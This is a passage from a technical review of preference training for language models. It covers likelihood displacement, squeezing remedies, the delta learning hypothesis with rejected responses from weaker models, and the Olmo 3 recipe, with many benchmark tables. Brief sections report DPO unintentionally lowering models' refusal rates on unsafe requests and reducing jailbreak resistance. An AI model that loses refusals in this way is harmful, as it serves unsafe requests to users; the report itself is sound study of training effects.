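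In their simplest experiment, the prompt contains a statement and the model says in one token whether it agrees. After an epoch of SFT on the chosen tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt and recorded the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
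| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | "Yes" or "yes" after a space |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", and "Yes" after a space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall in probability was harmless because Llama-3-8B shifted it from "Yes" to other spellings of the same word. The shift from "No" to "Yes" was not harmless, because it reversed the answer.

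Squeezing can't explain this, because at a single position the four-token model always raises the chosen token's probability. That model gives each logit its own parameter, but a real network computes a hidden vector from the context and takes its inner product with a vector for each token, so the logits of tokens with similar vectors rise and fall together.

Suppose the token vectors are (−1, 0) for No, (−1.5, 1) for Never and (1, 0) for Yes, and training changes only the hidden vector. A training step of size 1 that favors No over Never adds the difference between their vectors, (0.5, −1), to the hidden vector. This lowers No's logit by 0.5 and Never's by 1.75, and raises Yes's by 0.5. The gap between No and Never widens by 1.25, which lowers the loss. But if the model started with probabilities of 0.85 for No, 0.10 for Yes and 0.05 for Never, No drops to 0.75 and Yes rises to 0.24.

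These numbers are invented, but Razin and colleagues prove a general version of the result. The more closely the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens align, the more strongly training pushes down the chosen token's probability. Probability then moves to tokens whose vectors align with the difference between those two vectors, and these tokens can mean the opposite of the chosen one.

For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter as well. To compute their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, Razin and colleagues sum the hidden vectors over all positions of each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in score. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with the lowest scores.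 Pal and colleagues had proposed predicting the change from the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, but this did not work.

Displacement can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests, even when it is trained to refuse more. Razin and colleagues tried to raise the refusal rates of two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, a judge model labelled them, and DPO trained on the pairs. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so training mostly pushed one refusal down relative to another and moved probability away from refusals in general.

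All of these negatives were on-policy. When the models trained on pairs from a range of other models, labelled by human raters, they did not suffer this damage, and the probability of the chosen responses rose. Those pairs also differed in how they were labelled and in the contrast between their two responses, so the comparison doesn't show that off-policy negatives are safer. But the damage shows that sampling negatives from the model itself doesn't protect against displacement.

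The two theories point in different directions for a typical negative from a weaker model. According to Ren and Sutherland, the danger lies in rejected responses that are very unlikely. Razin and colleagues locate it in rejected responses that resemble the chosen one in the model's hidden vectors. A clumsy, badly formatted answer from a much smaller model may be very unlikely and not similar at all, in which case squeezing predicts trouble and the CHES score does not. (Length complicates this, since the score tends to be higher when the rejected response is the longer one.)

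It is also unclear how often displacement needs fixing. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved instruction-following and benchmark results in many models, which suggests displacement is often benign. The thesis acknowledges that a response's probability can change without a change in the model's ability, so measurements of squeezing alone cannot explain benchmark gains.

### Curvature

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, describe squeezing in terms of curvature, which here means how quickly the gradient changes as the logits move in a given direction. They follow the residual, the vector of the model's probabilities minus the target. Along each direction of curvature $\lambda$, one step multiplies the residual by approximately

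$$1 - \eta\mu\lambda$$

where $\mu$ is the squared length of the feature vector that the network passes to its last layer. An ordinary step towards a target has a positive $\eta$, so the residual shrinks, and it shrinks fastest where the curvature is high. A step against a rejected response amounts to a negative $\eta$, so the residual grows, again fastest where the curvature is high.

In the four-token example, the direction of highest curvature is roughly A against B, with a curvature of about 0.37, while the direction that mainly involves D has a curvature of about 0.001. Pushing D down therefore mostly moves probability from B to A, which matches the first table.

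Luo and colleagues' remedy adapts sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing method that computes the gradient at a slightly shifted point, where the loss is higher, instead of at the current weights. This changes the factor to

$$1 - \eta\mu(\lambda + \tilde\rho\lambda^2)$$

where $\tilde\rho$ is proportional to the size of the shift. The additional term depends on the square of the curvature, so it acts mainly on the directions that cause squeezing. For the rejected response, $\tilde\rho$ must be negative like $\eta$, because a positive value would make the growth faster. Full SAM needs a second pass through the network and nearly doubles the cost of training. Luo and colleagues' version, logits-SAM, shifts only the weights of the output layer, which costs almost nothing extra.

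When they tested SAM on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it raised the log-probability of chosen responses, slowed its fall for rejected ones and stopped it from rising for the most likely ones. They also report that logits-SAM consistently improved DPO on benchmarks with Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT. The theory is less secure than these results because it treats the chosen and rejected updates separately and holds the features fixed, which leaves out the cancellation at shared positions and the spread between contexts.

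### Other remedies

Ren and Sutherland proposed making the rejected responses more likely before DPO by including them in SFT along with the chosen ones. They measured how often ChatGPT or Claude preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model with ordinary SFT. Before DPO, their model won only 47% of the comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude, although its win rate with Claude had fallen to 54% by the sixth epoch. According to the thesis, training on rejected responses in this way could be unsafe when they contain harmful material.

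Mouiche and Bahi later compared this remedy with several others on Pythia-410M. The figures below are changes in log-probability on Anthropic-HH, measured in nats. Separation is the change for the chosen response minus the change for the rejected response.

| Method | What it does | Separation | Chosen | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Standard loss | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | Imitates both responses first | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
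| DPO-Shift | Scales the rejected term by the same factor for all pairs | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | Aims for a finite margin | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | Ties rewards to a fixed target | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, average token | Weakens unlikely negatives | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | Weakens unlikely negatives | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Extended SFT did not stop the probability of the chosen responses from falling, so its higher win rates in the earlier experiment may have another cause. With Mouiche and Bahi's gate, that probability rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset they tried.

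However, Cal-DPO did almost as well without checking how likely the rejected response is, which weakens the case that very unlikely negatives are the specific problem. It may be enough to stop the loss from rewarding ever greater separation between chosen and rejected responses. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute squeezing to the leftover gradient from easy negatives, not to a flaw in preference training itself. But limiting separation cannot be the whole answer, because extended SFT ended with about the same separation as the gate and a far worse result for the chosen responses.

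Bounded-DPO (Cho and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss to limit the influence of the rejected response, but otherwise keeps DPO's structure. DPO-Positive (Pal and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the chosen response more support than the standard loss does, though descriptions differ on what triggers this support. Mouiche and Bahi describe the method as preventing the chosen response's likelihood from falling, while *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes it as multiplying the chosen gradient by up to 50 when the rejected response has a low probability.

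A simpler way to provide that support is to add an SFT term for the chosen response to the DPO loss. The term acts only on the chosen response and keeps its strength when the loss weight shrinks. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals. Running standard DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more than adding the SFT term did on the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals began to fall again when they kept more.

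## Can rejected responses from weaker models improve a stronger model?

Training on unlikely rejected responses can shift probability to unintended outputs, yet several recipes deliberately take rejected responses from weaker models. The evidence behind this practice comes from experiments by Geng and colleagues. In most of them, a weak model wrote the chosen responses and an even weaker one wrote the rejected responses, and training on these pairs usually improved a stronger model.

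Their explanation is the delta learning hypothesis. Let $\mu(x, y)$ be the usefulness of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $M$ be the model to improve. The hypothesis holds that there are natural pairs, with $\mu(x, y_c) > \mu(x, y_r)$, that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen response is no better than what $M$ can already produce, so SFT on it hurts or at best doesn't help.
2. Preference training on the pair makes $M$ better than the chosen response.

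Worded this way, the hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so one good dataset would confirm it. It is harder to establish how common these pairs are and how much the rejected response contributes.

In a pilot experiment, Geng and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many models scored by GPT-4. They removed every response from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. This left only responses from models rated below the two Llama 3 models they wanted to improve. DPO on the remaining pairs raised Llama 3.2 3B's average score on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 59.0, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 63.9 to 64.5. SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered the averages to 54.0 and 56.1, respectively.

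Training the model to imitate the weak answers made it worse, while training it to prefer those same answers over even worse ones improved it slightly. This comparison may overstate what the rejected responses contributed, because the SFT runs also used higher learning rates and had no loss weight to slow them down. GPT-4 chose the better response in each pair, so the supervision was not entirely weak.

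### Counting headings

In the next experiment, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings when asked to include them. The researchers then trained it on responses with fewer.

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
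| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT on three-heading responses reduced the number of headings, as one would expect. DPO with three-heading responses as chosen and two-heading responses as rejected increased the number to 81.1. Reversing the pairs nearly eliminated headings, and pairs with equal counts changed almost nothing, so the direction of the difference mattered.

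The result is less impressive as an improvement because the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO pushed the model along the difference between the two responses, past any sensible point. This would be a serious problem if the difference were an incidental matter of style. However, some of the overshoot may be specific to headings, since SFT on responses with nine headings also overshot, to 24.6 headings.

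The experiment also gives little information about text from other models, because Llama 3.2 3B wrote all the training responses itself. It was instructed to include an exact number of headings.

### The model's own answers against a weaker model's

The experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of off-policy negatives kept the chosen responses on-policy. Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B answered the same 50,000 prompts using greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. The 8B model was then trained with its own answers as chosen and the 3B model's as rejected, so no chosen response was better than what it could already write.

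The table gives the average score over eight benchmarks and the individual scores on three of them. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) tests general reasoning.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average | GSM8K | IFEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 83.7 | 78.2 | 72.7 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 72.1 |
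| DPO, its own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 | 84.2 | 80.0 | 71.4 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 72.1 |

The average gain across the eight benchmarks is 0.4 points. Seven of the eight improved, but IFEval's 1.8-point gain accounts for about half of the total. IFEval has roughly 540 prompts, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is nearly as large as the gain.

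Geng and colleagues also chose the learning rate and beta by GSM8K accuracy, which biases the GSM8K score slightly upward. They report one result for each condition and no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether the true gain is 0.4, zero or somewhat larger.

The comparison between the two orders is a little stronger, because they differ by 1.1 points. If DPO training on these texts helped regardless of which answer was preferred, the reversed pairs should have helped too. But training on the reversed pairs also lowers the probability of the stronger model's own answers, which could do harm however good the 3B model's answers are. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model learned about quality or about whose text to prefer.

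Geng and colleagues also modified the standard loss slightly by dividing each response's log-ratio by its length, and they set beta to 5 or 10. For two 500-token responses, a beta of 5 here is equivalent to 0.01 in the standard loss, so the loss weight falls slowly and even an easy negative can keep most of its gradient for a long time.

### Post-training an 8B model

The gains were much larger for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had gone through SFT but not yet preference training. For preference training, the original Tülu 3 recipe collects responses to about 271,000 prompts from a pool of strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o then scores the responses, which costs about $10,000.

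Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses. One small model wrote all the chosen responses, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote all the rejected ones. No judge checked whether the chosen response in each pair was better. The averages below cover eleven benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Rejected model's own score | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
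|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 63.0 |

Training on the best of the three datasets worked as well as training on the original data, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. The lead of 0.4 points isn't meaningful and comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against another model's. On the other ten benchmarks, the two models differ by 0.03 points on average. Geng and colleagues reported the best of five random seeds for this dataset, and the Tülu 3 developers had also chosen the best of several seeds for theirs. The six-point gain over the starting model is too large to be explained by picking the best seed.

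Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as Tülu-3-8B-SFT on average, but their strengths differ a lot. The next table compares them on some of the benchmarks, including PopQA, which tests factual recall, and DROP, which tests reasoning about a passage.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 3B | Tülu-3-8B-SFT before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
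| IFEval | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| PopQA | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| BBH | 57.6 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| DROP | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 |

On MATH, the chosen responses came from a much better model, so the 11.4-point gain is not an example of learning from weak data. Qwen 2.5 3B was the weaker model on only four of the eleven benchmarks, the last four in the table. The average gain on those four was 2.6 points, mostly from IFEval, compared with 8.1 points on the other seven.

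Two other examples are cleaner. Llama 3.2 3B scored slightly below Tülu-3-8B-SFT on GSM8K (75.7 against 76.0), but DPO with its responses as chosen and the 1B model's as rejected raised Tülu's score to 81.5. SFT on the 3B model's responses lowered Tülu's score to 70.3, according to *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), a set of slides on taking the method from research into practice. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was weaker still, at 66.2, and DPO with its responses as chosen and the 0.5B model's as rejected raised Tülu's score to 79.8. In both cases, DPO left Tülu well above the model that generated the chosen responses, as the second condition requires.

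The result also held when Geng and colleagues changed the labels, the loss or the student model. GPT-4o's labels matched the model-size labels on 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9. Training with SimPO, a related preference method that has no reference model, gave 62.4. OLMo-2-7B-SFT rose from 50.0 to 55.0 when trained on responses from the same two Qwen models, compared with 54.8 when trained on its original preference data.

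Training also made Tülu less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Its score fell from 90.1 to 74.7 with the best weak dataset and to 79.1 with the original data. Qwen 2.5 3B is less resistant to jailbreaks than the 1.5B model, and Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu became less resistant by learning from this difference too. This can't fully explain the drop, because Llama 3.2 3B is more resistant than the 1B model, and training on that pair still lowered Tülu's score to 82.0.

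### Twenty-one pairs of models

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B, which gives 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pair, with the larger model's responses as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset. They measured the quality gap by having GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5.

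The student's benchmark average rose as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve, though many models had written its responses and a judge had ranked them. Both that dataset and the successful 3B-over-1.5B dataset have gaps beyond 0.55, which may be why they performed equally well.

The quality of the chosen responses mattered less. For each model that generated chosen responses, Geng and colleagues took the best result across the smaller models it was paired with. This favours the larger models, since the 72B model was paired with six smaller models and the 1.5B model with only one. Even so, results hardly improved once the model generating the chosen responses was about as good as the student.

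Unlike DPO, SFT helped only when the responses came from a model better than the student, and the gain kept growing with the strength of that model. Even SFT on the 72B model's responses helped less than DPO with the 3B model's responses as chosen. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been trained on strong responses, including some from GPT-4o, so it may have had little to gain from more SFT.

Three datasets did not fit the pattern. Pairing chosen responses from the 1.5B model with rejected responses from the 0.5B model helped less than the gap between them would predict. Geng and colleagues point out that the 1.5B model was the only source of chosen responses much weaker than the student, so a large gap may not fully compensate when the chosen responses fall below some minimum quality.

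The other two made the student worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses. The 32B model wrote the rejected responses in one, and the 14B model wrote them in the other. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell during training, a case of likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

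These failures are also the study's best evidence that the rejected responses themselves matter. Six datasets used the 72B model's responses as the chosen ones, so they differed mainly in which model generated the rejected ones. The student got worse when the rejected responses came from the 32B or 14B model and improved when they came from any of the four smaller models.

### What changes along with quality

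Rejected responses from a smaller model are worse, but they are probably also less likely under the student, and they may differ more from the chosen responses in length, layout and phrasing. Geng and colleagues measured the quality gap but didn't vary it separately from these other properties, so we can't tell from the curve which difference produced the gain.

The other differences between chosen and rejected responses can be large. In the 1.5B-over-0.5B data, one of the three weak datasets in the post-training experiment, rejected responses averaged 1,318 tokens and chosen ones 777. Geng and colleagues think this may be because the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. A response like that is worse than the chosen one, and also more unusual and easier to recognise.

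Most of the experiments also took both responses from other models. The six 72B datasets vary the negatives and keep the chosen responses fixed, so their results isolate the effect of the negatives, but only for that set of chosen responses. They don't show what the same negatives would do when paired with the student's own answers. One experiment did use the student's own answers as the chosen responses, but it tested only one weaker model and the gain was 0.4 points. Even there, the rejected answers were worse on average, probably less likely under the student, and from a different model, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

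The paper's mathematical argument doesn't resolve this either. Geng and colleagues prove for logistic regression, a much simpler model, that the difference between two weak teachers usually points in a useful direction.

### Reasoning and search

In 2026 two other groups found similar gains in new settings. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on 16,500 mathematics problems, using two preference datasets. One had a 7B model's solutions as chosen and a 3B model's as rejected, without checking whether the answers were correct. The other had correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected. DPO improved Nemotron-8B by similar amounts on both datasets, but SFT on the 7B model's solutions made it worse.

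Lee and colleagues then kept the 3B model's solutions as the negatives and used stronger and stronger models for the chosen ones. Mathematics scores barely changed, while scores on science and code kept rising. This partly conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding that better chosen responses soon stop helping. Because the negatives never changed, the experiment doesn't show how much they contributed.

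Another of their experiments does not fit the hypothesis well. Nemotron-4B wrote correct and incorrect solutions to 3,500 problems, and Lee and colleagues trained the 8B model on pairs with all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions as the chosen and rejected responses. The untrained model scored about 71.1% on mathematics, and the trained versions scored between 71.9% and 73.0%. Correct-over-incorrect pairs did best, but even incorrect-over-correct pairs improved the score.

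Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning rather than from whether the answer is right. That is plausible for pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong, but less convincing for the incorrect-over-correct pairs, where the chosen reasoning is presumably worse on average. Some of the gain may come from DPO training regardless of which response is better, although differences of a point or two could also be partly noise. However, reversing the pairs lowered the average in Geng and colleagues' own-response experiment.

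Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, extended the method to search agents, which look things up over several steps before they answer. Their main student was Qwen3-8B, which scored higher than every model that wrote its training responses. Training on responses from the best single pair of models raised the student's average by 4.7 points on reasoning benchmarks and 3.0 on search. SFT on the chosen responses from Qwen3 4B made the student worse, as in the earlier studies.

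In preliminary runs of the search experiments, DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 0.97 to 0.83. Sun and colleagues therefore switched to ORPO, a preference method that includes an SFT term, and the share returned to 0.97. They had also removed badly formatted responses from the chosen side but kept them on the rejected side, so the student may have partly learned the correct format. That is useful for a search agent but provides little evidence about weak negatives in general.

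### When a single pair of models falls short

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the main contrary result. In the original preference data for OLMo 2 1B, a judge model had ranked responses from many models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from a larger and a smaller model of the same family, as Geng and colleagues had done. The table shows changes in the benchmark average, in points.

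| Student | Many models, ranked by a judge | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | Average of five single pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | +1.14 | −2.99 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
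| Aya-23-8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | – | – |
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | +0.46 | −0.14 | – |

The judge-ranked data did better for all seven students, and the Qwen3 pair made three of them worse. Curci and colleagues blame features that identify the author but have nothing to do with quality. Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 40%. A classifier that looks only for bold text, and guesses when both or neither response has it, would pick the chosen response 75% of the time. In general its accuracy is

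$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the rates at which the two models use the feature. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the same two models write all of them. With a varied pool of authors, the feature appears on the chosen side in some pairs and on the rejected side in others, so it becomes a less reliable clue.

The measurements fit this account. Students learned to separate chosen from rejected responses much more accurately on single-pair data, without a matching gain on benchmarks. The larger model's response was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs. Lengths were nearly balanced in the OLMo 2 pairs, but a simple classifier could still tell the two models in one pair apart fairly well on GSM8K from formatting alone. Geng and Lambert report related problems in practice, including length bias and models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT,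 DeepSeek or Qwen.

Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic features and retrain, so the causal link remains unproven. Their main comparison also changes several things, since the judge-ranked responses differ in source as well as labels. The early single-pair runs may have used learning rates that were too high. A rate of $10^{-6}$ often caused severe damage, and the first search went no lower than $10^{-7}$. Later runs went down to $10^{-8}$, but the gains were still small.

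It is not clear why Geng and colleagues got much larger gains from the same idea. Earlier preference training may explain part of the difference, since several of Curci and colleagues' student models had already gone through it, and Geng and colleagues' gains on such models were also small, between 0.4 and 1.2 points. But it doesn't explain the result for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which had only gone through SFT.

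For that student, the quality of the negatives may matter. Three of the five pairs took their rejected responses from OLMo2-1B-Instruct or Gemma2-9B, which score 67% and 80% on GSM8K, while the student scores 52%. Those pairs lowered its average by 0.44 to 0.88 points, while the two pairs with negatives from Qwen3 0.6B raised it by 0.46 and 0.67. The drops resemble the harm from 72B-over-14B pairs in Geng and colleagues' study. The other students don't show the same pattern, since the Gemma pair gave small gains to all four that trained on it.

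Curci and colleagues tested the role of variety more directly by mixing responses from nine models, ranked by each model's benchmark scores instead of by a judge. The mixture beat the average single pair for three of four students, but beat the best single pair for only two. Sun and colleagues likewise found that training on data from several pairs together gave a lower score than training on the best pair alone. They did better by training a separate set of weight changes on each pair and then merging them, which raised Qwen3-8B's scores by 6.8 points on reasoning and 7.3 on search.

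## Which released models were trained this way, and what did they gain?

Curci and colleagues gained little from single pairs of models, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used one such pair in training much of its Olmo 3 family, which it released in November 2025 in 7B and 32B sizes, together with the training data. Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Each went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer. Qwen3 0.6B wrote all the rejected responses for Think and many of those for Instruct.

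### From a judged pool to a fixed pair

Ai2 used a judge to build the preference pairs for its earlier models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. For OLMo 2, according to *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), the developers sampled responses to each prompt from a pool of 20 models and had GPT-4o grade them. They used the best response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest, which gave 378,341 pairs.

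That method needs a varied pool of models, and few open models at the time produced reasoning traces. For Olmo 3 Think, the developers therefore took up the heuristic of Geng and colleagues and let model size decide which response was better:

1. They took prompts from the Instruct model's SFT data and added two older collections, one of them UltraFeedback. The 32B model's set has 200,000 prompts, and the 7B model trained on 150,000 pairs.
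2. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response to each prompt and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, both in thinking mode.
3. They filtered only the chosen responses, removing unsuitable topics and text that named another developer's model. They left the rejected responses alone, since a faulty one might provide a useful contrast. Then they removed prompts that overlapped with the benchmarks.
4. Long reasoning traces are expensive to generate, so they compared mixtures of prompts using short answers first. They generated reasoning traces only for the three best mixtures.
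5. They trained for one epoch and tried several learning rates and dataset sizes.

The filter applies only to chosen responses, so rejected ones can still contain claims to be Qwen. This teaches the model not to make that claim, but it also gives the model an easy way to tell the chosen response from the rejected one in some pairs.

Like Geng and colleagues, the developers used length-normalised DPO. With their beta of 5, a margin of 2 requires an average separation of 0.4 nats per token, or 2,000 nats in total for reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens. The 7B model may never have come close to that separation, because its learning rate was only $8 \times 10^{-8}$ and one epoch was about 1,200 steps. If so, even very easy negatives kept most of their loss weight throughout training.

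Limiting the dataset size served as a form of early stopping. In tests on the Instruct model, scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, and further training could lower them. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still rising at that point, so the best dataset size depended on the benchmark.

### The same chosen responses without the negatives

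The developers also tried SFT on the chosen responses alone, using a development version of the 7B model. In the table below, GPQA contains difficult science questions, AGIEval contains exam questions, and HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench contain programming problems.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 7B model before | After SFT on chosen | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 90.9 | 14.8 | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
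| AIME 2024 | 80.3 | 11.2 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.0 | 15.2 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 89.6 | 34.4 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| BBH | 90.6 | 41.5 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 78.2 | 29.8 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| GPQA | 64.7 | 27.2 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| MMLU | 88.8 | 55.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| AGIEval | 90.2 | 59.2 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| IFEval | 87.4 | 62.3 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
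| Average | 83.2 | 35.1 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

SFT on the chosen responses lowered every score, while DPO with the same chosen responses raised the average by 2.6 points. The chosen responses therefore can't explain the gain alone, and the rejected ones seem essential. But the comparison probably used a higher learning rate for SFT, a weakness it would share with Geng and colleagues' pilot experiment. For the released 7B model, the learning rate was about 600 times as high in the SFT stage as in DPO.

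The developers suspect that SFT failed because the chosen responses were weaker than the reasoning traces the model had already imitated. That may be right, but Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, outscored the 7B model on all ten benchmarks, by 13 points on average, so the 7B model was not learning from text worse than its own. Even after DPO, it surpassed Qwen3 32B only on HumanEval+, by 0.6 points. The experiment shows that a good response can help as part of a preference pair even when imitating it does not.

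The gains also tended to be somewhat larger on benchmarks where the two Qwen models' scores were further apart. The four benchmarks with the widest gaps (the two AIME sets and the two programming benchmarks) all improved, by 3.4 to 7.5 points. IFEval had the narrowest gap and lost 4.5 points. With ten benchmarks this is only a rough pattern, and BBH is an exception, with a 49-point gap and a small loss. Still, the pattern roughly fits the idea that DPO mostly teaches whatever separates the two models' responses. The topics of the prompts predict the gains less well, since mathematics and code together made up only about a fifth of the 32B model's prompts.

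### What the Think models gained and lost

The released models show much the same mixture of gains and losses. IFBench is a harder test of instruction following than IFEval.

| Benchmark | 7B before DPO | 7B after DPO | 7B after RL | 32B before DPO | 32B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
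| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| PopQA | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 37.0 | 34.4 |

Most of these changes are too big to be evaluation noise. The developers ran the same model several times on each benchmark and found standard deviations of about 0.3 points for MATH and LiveCodeBench, 0.5 for AIME 2024 and 0.9 for IFEval. Those figures don't cover variation between training runs. The 7B model's drop on MATH is odd because the model improved on the harder AIME problems. The 32B model's MATH score didn't drop. Instruction-following scores fell for both model sizes on both tests.

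Reinforcement learning more than restored the lost instruction following, but DPO was still useful. In single runs on the 7B model, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly after SFT raised the ten-benchmark average from 70.1 to 71.9. DPO alone raised it to 72.7, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1.

The developers also gave the 7B model up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The model solved more problems by this measure after DPO than before, although its outputs had become less varied. This suggests that DPO did more than make the model's most likely answers even likelier, since that alone would have made extra attempts less useful.

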